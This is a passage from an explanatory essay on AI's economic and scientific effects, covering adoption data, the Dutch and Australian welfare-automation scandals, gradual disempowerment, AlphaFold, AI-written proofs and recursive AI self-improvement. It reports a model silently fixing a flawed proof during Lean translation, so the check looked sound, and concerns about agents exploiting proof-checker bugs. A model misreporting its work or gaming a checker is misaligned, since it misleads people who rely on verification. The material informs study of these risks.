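The Census series does not yet show where adoption will level off either. Under the question wording introduced in November 2025, the share of firms using AI rose from 17.3 to 24.6 per cent in under eleven months. A logistic curve through those two points with a ceiling of 100 per cent reaches 71 per cent in October 2030, while one with a ceiling of 40 per cent reaches only 39 per cent. Between the two observations, the curves always differ by less than half a point, which is smaller than many of the changes from one survey to the next. Growth was faster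 in the second half of the period, which suggests that adoption had not begun to level off, but such a short series is weak evidence. Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* found an earlier acceleration under the old wording, from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024, but calls that result exploratory.

### Productivity and profits so far

In a survey by Yotzov and colleagues, nine in ten executives reported that AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. This is compatible with a small effect, because a manager would hardly notice the gain of half a per cent that the calculation from hours gives.

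Such a gain would be just as hard to find in national statistics. American productivity has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1947, but the rate varies widely from year to year. Output per hour fell in 2022 and rose by more than 2 per cent in 2024, and AI probably had little effect on either change. A gain of half a per cent spread over three years would be too small to distinguish from such swings. If AI added a full percentage point to annual growth, economists would probably detect it within several years, though they would still have to rule out other causes.

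In McKinsey's survey, the share of large firms scaling agents rose from 27 to 40 per cent in a year, but the share of respondents reporting any effect from AI on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. Some firms may be spending on reorganisation that has not yet produced a return. Others may have become more productive and passed the gain on to customers through lower prices, so the lack of profit growth is only weak evidence that productivity has not risen.

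The executives expect larger effects over the next three years, with AI raising productivity by 1.4 per cent and output by 0.8 per cent, and cutting employment by 0.7 per cent. Employees in the same study expect AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5 per cent. The executives' productivity forecast is twice what Acemoglu expected over ten years, but the Bureau of Economic Analysis paper is a reason for caution. It found that firms predicted well how much they would use AI by late 2025, but that the reasons early adopters gave for using it did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

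### The dispute over young workers

Most firms report that AI has had no effect on jobs. The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses how AI changed their total employment over six months, and *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026) compares the answers. In the winter of 2023–24, 2.8 per cent reported an increase and 2.6 per cent a decrease. Two years later, when far more firms were using AI, 2.3 per cent reported an increase, 2.0 per cent a decrease and 95.7 per cent no change. Results were similar for small and large firms.

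Using payroll data, Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. They do not claim that AI has reduced employment in general, and the title of their update begins "No Widespread Displacement".

Both findings could be true. Workers in their early twenties in exposed jobs are a small part of the labour force, and a firm that hires fewer juniors but more experienced staff can report no change in total headcount. Xupeng Chen, whose model appears above, expects a hiring freeze to be the first sign of displacement and the hardest to detect, because layoff statistics do not include jobs that firms never created.

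Whether AI caused the gap is less certain. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the time ChatGPT appeared. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI are in those companies. Researchers can compare young and older workers within the same firm, which removes shocks that affect everyone there equally, but a firm short of money often stops hiring beginners first. If the gap is mainly a result of interest rates and earlier overhiring, it should narrow when hiring recovers. It should widen as firms use AI more intensively if AI is responsible, starting in the occupations where firms hand whole tasks to AI.

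## Automated welfare decisions in the Netherlands and Australia

Most American firms report that AI has had little effect on them, and few have reorganised their work around it. In the 2010s, by contrast, welfare agencies in the Netherlands and Australia built letters, deadlines and debt collection around the results of software far simpler than a chatbot. The Australian system did little more than divide a year's income by the number of fortnights. Together, the two agencies wrongly demanded money from hundreds of thousands of people.

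### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch state pays parents a childcare benefit in advance, based on their expected income and costs, and corrects the amount later. From 2013 the benefits office, part of the tax administration, used a risk classification model to score new applications, and employees checked those with the highest scores by hand. The model was trained on past applications that staff had marked as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In July 2020 the Dutch Data Protection Authority concluded that using nationality in this way was unlawful and discriminatory.

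A high score only started an investigation. The employee asked for contracts, invoices and proof of payment, and the office could stop the benefit in the meantime. Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. If they could not prove they had paid their full share, the office decided they were entitled to nothing and reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose a mother received €12,000 and had to contribute €1,500. If she had receipts for only €1,300, she would have to repay the full €12,000.

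Parents on low incomes received the largest benefits, so they faced the largest repayment demands. The office also refused many of them a payment plan, saying they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Appeals seldom helped, because the country's highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019.

The office selected some victims without the model. It investigated childminding agencies suspected of fraud and stopped the benefits of their customers as a group, including about 300 families at one agency in 2014. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee concluded in its report *Unprecedented Injustice* that the state had violated fundamental principles of the rule of law. It blamed parliament and the courts as well as ministers and officials. The government resigned on 15 January 2021. At the time, it estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected.

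### Robodebt

Robodebt, as it was popularly known, was an Australian scheme to recover welfare overpayments. It was the largest part of a package that the government expected to save 1.7 billion Australian dollars over five years. In 2022 a new government set up a Royal Commission, a public inquiry with the power to compel evidence. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the inquiry's overview of what happened.

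The Department of Human Services had long compared the income people declared with what their employers reported to the tax office. In about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year, a compliance officer read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for exact payments. Under Robodebt, the department dropped most of this work and told people to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not answer or could not disprove the employer's figure, the system spread that figure evenly over the period and calculated a debt from the average.

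By law, benefits depended on what a person actually earned in each fortnight. Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights she truthfully reports no income and receives a benefit of $500. Under simplified rules, the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above $100 a fortnight. Averaging gives:

assumed income = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000 a fortnight

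assumed benefit due = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50 a fortnight

apparent debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

She owes nothing, but the system bills her for 90 per cent of the benefit she received. The scheme could automatically add a 10 per cent penalty, which would bring the total to $6,435.

Averaging would have given the right answer for someone with the same income every fortnight, but very few people on benefits had such a steady income. Peter Whiteford, who reported to the Royal Commission, points out in Austaxpolicy that nearly 1.2 million people received Newstart, an unemployment benefit, at some point in 2015–16, but only about 783,000 were receiving it at the start of the year. Many of the others had presumably worked for part of the year, like the woman in the example.

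To clear herself, a recipient would have to find payslips that might be five years old, though the department's own website had advised people to keep them for six months. Officials left the compliance division's telephone number out of the letters to make people respond online. Some letters went to old addresses. Only about 40 per cent of people made contact in the 2015 pilots, so the department could have predicted that averaging would determine the result for most of the others.

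According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), the government unlawfully claimed at least $1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. A Senate committee's report, *Accountability and justice*, gives a slightly lower total and estimates that the government pursued about 381,000 of them for almost $752 million.

The scheme lasted four years despite early warnings. Government lawyers advised in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, and a briefing to ministers in February 2015 noted that the plan would need new legislation. The proposal that reached Cabinet the next month did not mention averaging and said that no legislation was needed. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, concluded that the scheme was lawful. Review tribunal members ruled against averaging in numerous cases, according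 to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, but the department kept using it. The department stopped only after the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised in September 2019 that parts of the process did not comply with the law.

The Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). It found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis, and it referred six people to the new National Anti-Corruption Commission. That commission's report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), concludes that one official intentionally misled colleagues during work on the Cabinet proposal and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The anti-corruption commission found no corrupt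 conduct by the other four, and it referred nobody for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

### What more capable software could have changed

A current AI model could have done parts of this work much better. It could have read photographs of payslips and matched employers' names correctly. Robodebt sometimes counted the same earnings twice because of matching errors. In the Netherlands, a more accurate risk model would have flagged fewer honest parents for investigation.

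But no system can work out from a yearly total what someone earned in a particular fortnight. A total of $26,000 fits both the woman in the example and someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight. Employers had the missing information, and compliance officers obtained it under the old procedure because the law let them demand it and the department paid them to do so.

The best argument for the frontier view here is that a capable AI agent might make these inquiries very cheaply. The department took staff out of the process to save money, and would have had less reason to skip the checks if they had cost almost nothing. But accurate checks would also have removed much of the expected saving. Officials had assumed that hundreds of thousands of discrepancies were debts, although staff had already reviewed the most promising files for each year and had probably found most of the money. A government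 that had counted on more than $1 billion in its budget might not have wanted to learn that there was much less to collect.

Other parts of the problem had nothing to do with capability. Only a court or parliament could change the Dutch all-or-nothing rule, and someone without internet access or a fixed address needs a person to talk to. Most of the 57 recommendations by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) concern law, oversight and staffing. They include a clear way to seek review of an automated decision, published rules and algorithms, a body to audit such systems, and more social workers. Another would require departments to attach legal advice to proposals they circulate to ministers.

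### Whether the software was incidental

Both affairs can largely be described as policy failures that happened to involve computers. A clerk could do Robodebt's averaging by hand, and in 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme that already relied on employers' figures when people did not respond. The Dutch all-or-nothing rule was older than the risk model, and many families got into trouble through group investigations that did not depend on the model's scores.

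Without its software, the Dutch scheme would still have had its harsh rule and hostile investigators, and would probably have done much of the same harm. In Australia, the government planned to review 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years, which would have taken compliance officers about 43 years at the old rate of 20,000 a year. The department could have hired more officers, but their wages would have used up some of the savings, and officers who read the files and spoke to people would have noticed that many of the debts were false. The errors came from policy, but the government could not have sent false debts to so many people without automation.

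The diffusion view explains this well. The technology behind Robodebt was decades old, and it did enormous harm once a department used it to replace its procedures. However, these two cases can't be used to estimate how often automated administration goes wrong, because governments seldom hold inquiries into systems that work.

### AI in government offices since 2024

Governments now have far more capable software, but they have used much of it for office work. In late 2024, 20,000 British civil servants tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that drafts and summarises documents. The Government Digital Service reported in 2025 that participants saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or about 6 per cent of their working time. The participants estimated these savings themselves, and the programmers in METR's first trial were badly wrong about how much time they had saved.

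The Department for Business and Trade evaluated a smaller trial from the same months and found no robust evidence that time savings had raised productivity. Measuring productivity was not a main aim of the evaluation, and the department collected little data on it, so the result does not rule out a gain. When evaluators watched people do set tasks, those with Copilot were faster at summaries and emails but slower and less accurate at analysing data in a spreadsheet.

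Other systems come closer to making decisions. The British Home Office tested a tool that summarises interviews with asylum seekers for the officials who decide their claims. A 2025 evaluation found that it saved 23 minutes per case, but the Home Office removed 9 per cent of the summaries from the pilot because they were inaccurate or lacked references to the interview. In the United States, Medicare began a pilot in six states in January 2026 in which companies use AI to help judge whether certain treatments are necessary before Medicare pays for them. The companies receive a share of the spending they prevent, so, like the officials behind Robodebt, they have a financial reason to favour one answer.

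In both cases a human still has to make the final decision, or at least any refusal. How much this protects people depends on how much time the official or clinician has and whether they look at the original evidence. Specialists who used the early mammogram software tended to overlook cancers it had not marked, and an asylum official could just as easily miss something that a summary left out.

An agency can also become too dependent on a system to stop using it easily. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that an organisation may keep full legal authority over an AI system but have no workable alternative to it. Australia could pause Robodebt in January 2017 because the scheme only collected debts. Pausing a system that assessed every new claim would leave people without money unless the agency had kept enough trained staff to take over.

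### The argument for gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) takes this concern about dependence much further. It argues that people could permanently lose influence over the state, the economy and culture as AI replaces them in one role after another, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

Kulveit and colleagues start from the premise that institutions serve people partly because they need them. This need may matter even more, they think, than the explicit influence people have through elections and consumer choice. A state needs workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and it needs most citizens to obey the law voluntarily. This gave governments a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers who will follow orders. The economy also depends on people. Wages and other payments for labour have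 made up around 60 per cent of American output for over a century, and consumers, who mostly live on what they earn, account for about 70 per cent of spending.

The next premise is that AI could remove this need. If AI systems did most of the work, governments could fund themselves by taxing AI companies and would lose less by neglecting their citizens' health or education. Automated surveillance and weapons would make a government less dependent on soldiers and police officers who might refuse an order. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little tax from their citizens, are a partial precedent. Political scientists have long argued that such states are less responsive to their people. However, Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so a state's source of income does not determine how it treats its citizens.

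Governments and firms would also have reasons to go ahead, even if nobody involved wanted people in general to lose power. A company that insisted on human oversight might lose customers to a faster competitor, and a country might fear falling behind its rivals, a fear that already shapes national AI strategies.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that using one institution to restrain another, for instance by having the state redistribute the profits of AI, would only move the problem to a different institution. Citizens would live on the state's payments instead of funding it, so the state would gain power over them and lose its reasons to listen to them. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence laws and public opinion in ways that made them richer still.

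None of these steps requires a sudden leap in capability. In the paper's milder outcome, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy until they struggle to afford necessities.

### Objections and replies

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that wages may disappear but questions why all humans would lose power. People would still own the capital, and AI could invest it for them. Governments could tax AI's income at more than 50 per cent. Heads of state and company directors would keep their formal powers, and if AI could be made to do what people intend, they could ask honest AI advisers to warn them of danger. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* considers it more likely that a small group of people would end up with most of the power. Its rough guess is that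 either this or a catastrophe caused by AI with the wrong goals is ten times as likely as everyone losing power even though AI behaves well.

This is a strong objection to the most extreme version of the argument, but it would be little comfort to people outside the small group. Property also depends on a state that enforces it. Someone who loses their savings today can go back to work, but someone who lives entirely on investments or state payments has no other income if those stop.

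It is also uncertain how much real influence formal power would give. Ministers still govern Britain in the king's name, though he has almost no say in what they do. But English kings lost much of their power through civil war and revolution, which looks more like an open struggle than a gradual, unnoticed drift.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the main weakness of such scenarios is that they leave out the struggle. They include feedback that worsens the problem but not feedback that would slow it down, such as protest, new political coalitions or people's dislike of having their choices taken away. He expects serious conflict to start before AI reaches the feared level of capability, because people will react to the prospect.

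The two welfare affairs partly support him. After years of opposition from journalists, lawyers and victims, the Dutch government resigned and Australia cancelled the debts. But these opponents relied on courts and elections, which Kulveit and colleagues worry would work less well against a state that no longer needed its citizens. Both countries still needed theirs, so the affairs cannot show whether opposition would succeed against such a state.

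A further objection is that only AI close to human ability across nearly all work could remove the need for people. The paper largely supports this, since its economic argument relies on machines that can do virtually any cognitive task better than humans. "Gradual" refers to the speed of the change, which would still eventually require very capable AI. AI now seems to be involved in only a few per cent of working time, and states clearly still need taxpayers.

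But people could lose some influence earlier. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of everyday AI use, suggests that people will compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If such teams are more productive but their work reflects human values less well, important decisions could drift away from what people want while humans are still involved in every one. Dependence on people could also end sooner in some areas than in others. A government with automated surveillance and weapons might stop needing the loyalty of its police and army long before it could do without its citizens' taxes.

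## AlphaFold and machine-written proofs in science

While the welfare agencies reorganised their work around very simple software, biologists adopted one of the most capable AI systems of its time without changing much about how their laboratories worked. Within a year or two, they had taken up AlphaFold, a program from the AI company DeepMind that predicts the shapes of proteins.

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. Reading the sequence of amino acids is cheap, but finding the shape by experiment, often by firing X-rays at a protein crystal, can take months or years. Some proteins never form usable crystals. For about fifty years, biologists had tried to calculate the shape from the sequence.

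### Shared data and an open competition

DeepMind could train AlphaFold because biologists had been collecting protein structures in a shared archive for half a century. The Protein Data Bank opened in 1971 with seven structures. Journals later made authors deposit their structures there, and by 2020 it held about 170,000. AlphaFold also used public databases of protein sequences. When two positions in a protein tend to change together as it evolves in different species, they probably touch in the folded shape.

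The field also had an agreed test, a competition called CASP that has been held every two years since 1994. Its organisers give entrants the sequences of proteins whose shapes experimenters have found but not yet published, so entrants cannot fit their methods to the answers. In 2020 AlphaFold's median score was 92.4 out of 100, and scores of about 90 are roughly comparable with experimental results. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021) described the method in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*.

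In July 2021 DeepMind and the European Bioinformatics Institute opened a free database of about 350,000 predicted structures. A year later it held more than 200 million. By late 2025 DeepMind counted over three million users, though this count doesn't measure how much they used it.

A biologist could download an AlphaFold prediction in the same kind of file as an experimental structure and open it in the same software, with a confidence score for each part. The laboratory then ran the kind of experiment it would have run anyway. Nobody had to approve the prediction or insure against mistakes. A wrong prediction might waste a few weeks of lab work, whereas a misread scan can harm a patient. DeepMind had also computed the structures in advance, so much of the integration was finished before most users arrived.

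Biologists still need experiments. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, compared predictions with experimental data and found errors even in some parts AlphaFold had scored as very reliable.

### From protein structures to medicines

In a 2025 analysis, the Innovation Growth Lab, which studies innovation policy, estimated that researchers who used AlphaFold 2 submitted over 40 per cent more new experimental structures. Their work was also about twice as likely to be cited in clinical articles. Stronger laboratories may have been quicker to use AlphaFold, so it may not explain the whole difference. But the higher number of submitted structures suggests that predictions aided experiments more than they replaced them.

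A protein's structure helps early in drug development, when chemists look for a molecule that fits a target in the body. A company then tests the molecule in animals, checks its safety in a small group of people (phase 1), looks for signs that it works in patients (phase 2) and confirms this in a much larger trial (phase 3). The whole process commonly takes 10 to 15 years, and about nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail.

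Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, is the best-known example of AI speeding up the early part of drug development. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI to choose the target and design the molecule, and says it had a candidate within about 18 months. The phase 2 results came out more than four years later. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* that patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on a placebo lost 20. With only 71 patients in four groups, the trial was too small to establish whether the drug works.

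At the start of 2026, no regulator had approved a drug whose molecule was designed by AI. The closest was arguably zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug found using both physics simulation and machine learning, which succeeded in phase 3 trials in December 2025. Isomorphic Labs, which DeepMind's chief executive founded in 2021 to build on AlphaFold, had not yet begun its first trial.

Slow trials are only part of the reason. Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, found that 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed phase 1, well above the usual rate. In phase 2, which first tests whether a drug works, 4 of 10 had passed, which is about normal. The numbers are small, but they suggest that AI had become good at designing safe molecules but was no better than people at knowing which biological process to interfere with, which is a lack of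 capability. If a better model raised the success rate in trials from one in ten to two in ten, companies would need half as many trial programmes for each new drug, even if every trial took just as long.

### Whether more papers mean more progress

The largest study of AI's effect on science as a whole is *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (2026), by Hao, Xu and colleagues. They trained a language model to classify papers by whether the research used AI, based on their titles and abstracts. They checked its classifications against experts' and applied it to 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences.

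Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as those who did not, received 4.84 times as many citations and became leaders of research projects 1.37 years earlier. But papers that used AI covered a 4.63 per cent narrower range of topics. The measure places every paper in a mathematical space, with similar papers close together, and compares how widely samples of papers with and without AI are spread. Engagement between scientists was also 22 per cent lower, because papers that built on the same AI work cited one another less often.

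AI probably doesn't account for all of the individual gains, since ambitious and well-funded scientists are more likely to try new methods. The narrowing is small, and it happens because AI works best where there is already a lot of data, which draws scientists towards subjects like protein structure and away from questions on which nobody has collected data yet.

In *Could AI Slow Science?* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor note that the number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by most measures progress did not speed up. If progress is limited by the time scientists have to absorb new ideas, producing papers faster will do little to speed it up. They also worry that good predictions can lead scientists to keep a bad theory. Ancient astronomers, for example, predicted the planets' movements quite well by adding more and more circles to a model with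 the Earth at its centre.

One reply is that the slowdown is uncertain. *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science* (Holst et al., 2024) argues that a well-known decline in groundbreaking papers came largely from missing references in the data, though the researchers who reported the decline dispute this. The complaint also fits AlphaFold poorly, because researchers can test the structures it predicts. And if AI could check and explain results as well as produce them, it would ease the bottleneck too. Mathematics has been a test of that last reply since September 2026.

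### The Navier–Stokes claim and the 722 manuscripts

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wanted to know whether the speed of a smooth flow can become infinite in a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* that an unreleased system had proved that this can happen. The problem is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. According to Mint's *What is Navier-Stokes problem?*, the proof describes a shrinking vortex driven by a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents worked on it in parallel and finished after 88 hours.

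People had already done much of the preparatory work. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related problems, with help from AI. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of the prize problems. Buckmaster and Alpöge alleged that OpenAI had used their ideas and data. OpenAI denied this.

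On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took the equivalent of three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* in Free Press Journal. *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model* in The Indian Express reports that nearly all the results came from one agent answering one prompt. The results include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

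### What a machine-checked proof establishes

About 42 per cent of the main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The author, human or machine, writes both the theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the basic rules of logic. If the kernel accepts the code, and the author has not added an extra assumption or left a step unfinished, the theorem is true as written in the code. A person still has to confirm that the code expresses the intended theorem.

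The most demanding check so far concerned the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's Claude, written in 17 million lines of Lean. The next day, the volunteers and developers behind Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Number theorists had already vetted the library's wording of the hypothesis, which Loeffler and Stoll had described more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several checking programs, written in different languages, then accepted the proof.

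The checkers can have bugs too. In 2026, AI models found several in Lean's kernel and similar programs, and some people began to wonder whether an AI agent might exploit a bug instead of finding a proof. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not seen an agent try this without being asked. He still built a new checker that comes with a mathematical proof that it cannot accept a false theorem. His checker was one of those used on the Riemann hypothesis.

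A Lean proof also says nothing about whether an accompanying paper is right. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, illustrate this with a school-level example:

p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1

GPT-6 Astra received a flawed proof that factorises p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)². This is wrong because the product equals −1 at x = 0, while p(0) = 1. When asked to translate the proof into Lean, the model silently used the correct factors, (x + 1)(x − 1)², and produced a valid proof of the same theorem. Anyone who saw only that the Lean code passed might conclude that the written proof was sound.

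Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. In one step, the paper's stated bound on a function's first *m* derivatives uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, while the closest Lean version needs *m* + 5. Elsewhere, the code reaches a different bound by a different argument. The researchers do not claim that the paper is wrong. Anders Hansen, one of the three, thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

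### What mathematicians have confirmed

By late September mathematicians generally believed the Navier–Stokes proof was correct but had learned little from its 166 pages. "The paper is not written for humans," Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University said in NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). He thought the proof could advance the field after serious rewriting.

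The October manuscripts have had a mixed reception. OpenAI withdrew three of them after a day because of a sign error in a proof and revised another 14, according to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the rest to be correct or repairable, but also expects some serious errors among the results without a Lean proof. He wants OpenAI to also publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. Another mathematician called some of the texts AI slop and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

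One of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function is never zero where the real part of its input exceeds 7/8. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis has confirmed this claim, because it shows that all the nontrivial zeros have real part exactly 1/2. The manuscript's own argument could still be wrong.

On 26 October OpenAI said its model had settled part of another prize problem by proving that Yang–Mills theory, a framework used in particle physics, is mathematically sound. Mathematicians cannot judge the result because OpenAI has kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decides what to do with it.

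### How much peer review is left

Referees for a mathematics journal check whether a proof is correct, whether the result is new, whether the paper credits earlier work, and whether it is important and clear enough to publish. Lean checks correctness better than people can, since no referee could have read 17 million lines.

Lean can check that a proof is correct, but it can't do the rest of a reviewer's work, such as checking that the proof credits earlier research. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results, all with Lean proofs. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting ones used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. Mathematicians also have far more to read now, like the reviewers at the software company that doubled its output of code.

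Before the Clay Institute considers a prize, a solution must appear in a qualifying publication and win general acceptance, and at least two years must pass, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis*. The institute has not decided whether to award a prize for the Riemann proof. Its president, Martin Bridson, says in International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the rules date from "a pre-AI era".

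### When a science has absorbed a discovery

Mathematicians can use a theorem before anyone understands its proof. The number theorist Dongryul Kim says that one of OpenAI's October results, a special case of the Hodge conjecture, removed several technical difficulties from his work. Yet nobody had checked the proof, and he was not sure that anyone understood it, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026), which relays a Financial Times report. If the proof fails, any of his work that depends on it fails too. A Lean proof would remove that risk, but he still would not know why the result is true.

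A stricter test is whether people can reuse the ideas behind a result in their own problems. Mathematicians did so within months with one AI discovery. In May 2026, OpenAI published a disproof of a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how often the same distance can occur among a set of points. By August, according to OpenAI, five papers by other mathematicians had followed from it. The Navier–Stokes proof has not passed this test, and the Riemann proof is too recent to judge. Alpöge admits that he is not yet an expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis*.

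Readers sometimes find that a model's proof solves more than the model was asked to solve. Outside researchers, including Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University, noticed that one of OpenAI's papers also solved a harder problem about the limits of computer circuits, according to Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which cites New Scientist.

The stricter test would be too strict for AlphaFold. Few of its users could explain how it predicts a protein's shape, but they can test the shape in the laboratory, which is enough for most of them. Mathematicians usually want the explanation as well. AI may eventually supply it, since a model could also rewrite a proof for human readers. A better model would then shorten this delay too, though people would still need time to read the result.

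### The forecast that AI would not discover new science by 2029

The joint statement of November 2025 predicted that AI would still not be independently discovering new science by early 2029. In mathematics, this looks wrong after less than a year. Whether the AI worked independently is debatable in some cases, because Alpöge steered Claude towards a promising approach and the Navier–Stokes proof followed closely on human work. It is much harder to dispute for the October manuscripts, most of which took a single prompt each. Some of the questions are so specialised that several mathematicians suspect the model came up with them. OpenAI did not answer when Scientific American asked about this.

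Mathematics may be the easiest science for AI to enter because, as in chess, a computer can check the result and a failed attempt uses only computing time. The forecast could still hold for sciences that depend on experiments, which can be slow. Rentosertib, for example, took four years to go from candidate to phase 2 results. The manuscripts are harder to reconcile with the diffusion view. The model that wrote them had no users outside OpenAI, so its discoveries did not have to wait for deployment, although mathematicians will need much longer to understand them.

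## AI systems that do AI research

AI research avoids most of the delay that mathematicians face with machine-written proofs, because the company that makes a discovery also uses it. A developer can use a new model to help develop the next one as soon as training ends, without waiting for a regulator, an insurer or a customer's lawyers. If the next model is better at research, the one after that should arrive sooner. On the frontier view, a laboratory could develop several generations of models before other firms had reorganised their work around the first.

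AI already helps with AI research on a small scale. According to Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, OpenAI advertised in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped to train a smaller model and saved researchers several weeks. But other technologies also help to improve themselves. Better chips run better chip-design tools, as *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) points out, yet chip-makers have still needed more and more research to keep improving chips at the same pace. The frontier view requires AI to speed up AI research faster than the problems get harder.

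### When self-improvement speeds up

Tom Davidson, a researcher at the think tank Forethought, and others adapt a standard economic model of innovation to this question:

growth rate of A = R^λ × A^(−β)

A is software quality, meaning how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how strongly extra research raises the growth rate, and β measures how much harder progress becomes as the software improves.

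While people do the research, R grows only as fast as the company can hire. If AI does it, better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or cleverer ones, so R rises in proportion to A. The formula then becomes:

growth rate of A = A^(λ − β)

Progress speeds up if λ is greater than β and slows down if λ is smaller. With β = 1, each doubling of A takes about 13 per cent less time than the previous one at λ = 1.2, and about 15 per cent more time at λ = 0.8. The table assumes that the first doubling takes a year.

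| λ (with β = 1) | First doubling | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Ten doublings in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 12 months | 13.8 months | 20.9 months | 20 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12 months | 10.4 months | 6.9 months | 5.8 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times better. At λ = 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than eight years. Real software could not improve infinitely in a finite time, so λ would eventually have to fall or β rise.

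A loop too weak to sustain itself could still change a great deal, because automation might suddenly raise research effort. Suppose effort jumps tenfold when AI takes over, with λ = 0.8. Growth becomes 6.3 times as fast and then slows with each doubling, returning to its old rate only after the software has become 10,000 times better. That would take under six years, compared with about 13 at the old rate of one doubling a year. If effort can jump like that, whether λ exceeds β matters less for the first few years than people on both sides of the dispute tend to suggest.

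In the model, AI could match the best human researchers and progress could still slow down, if the difficulty of finding new ideas rose quickly enough. The mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an intelligence explosion therefore does not follow in the model. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly places the transition at a stability boundary rather than at any particular level of intelligence.

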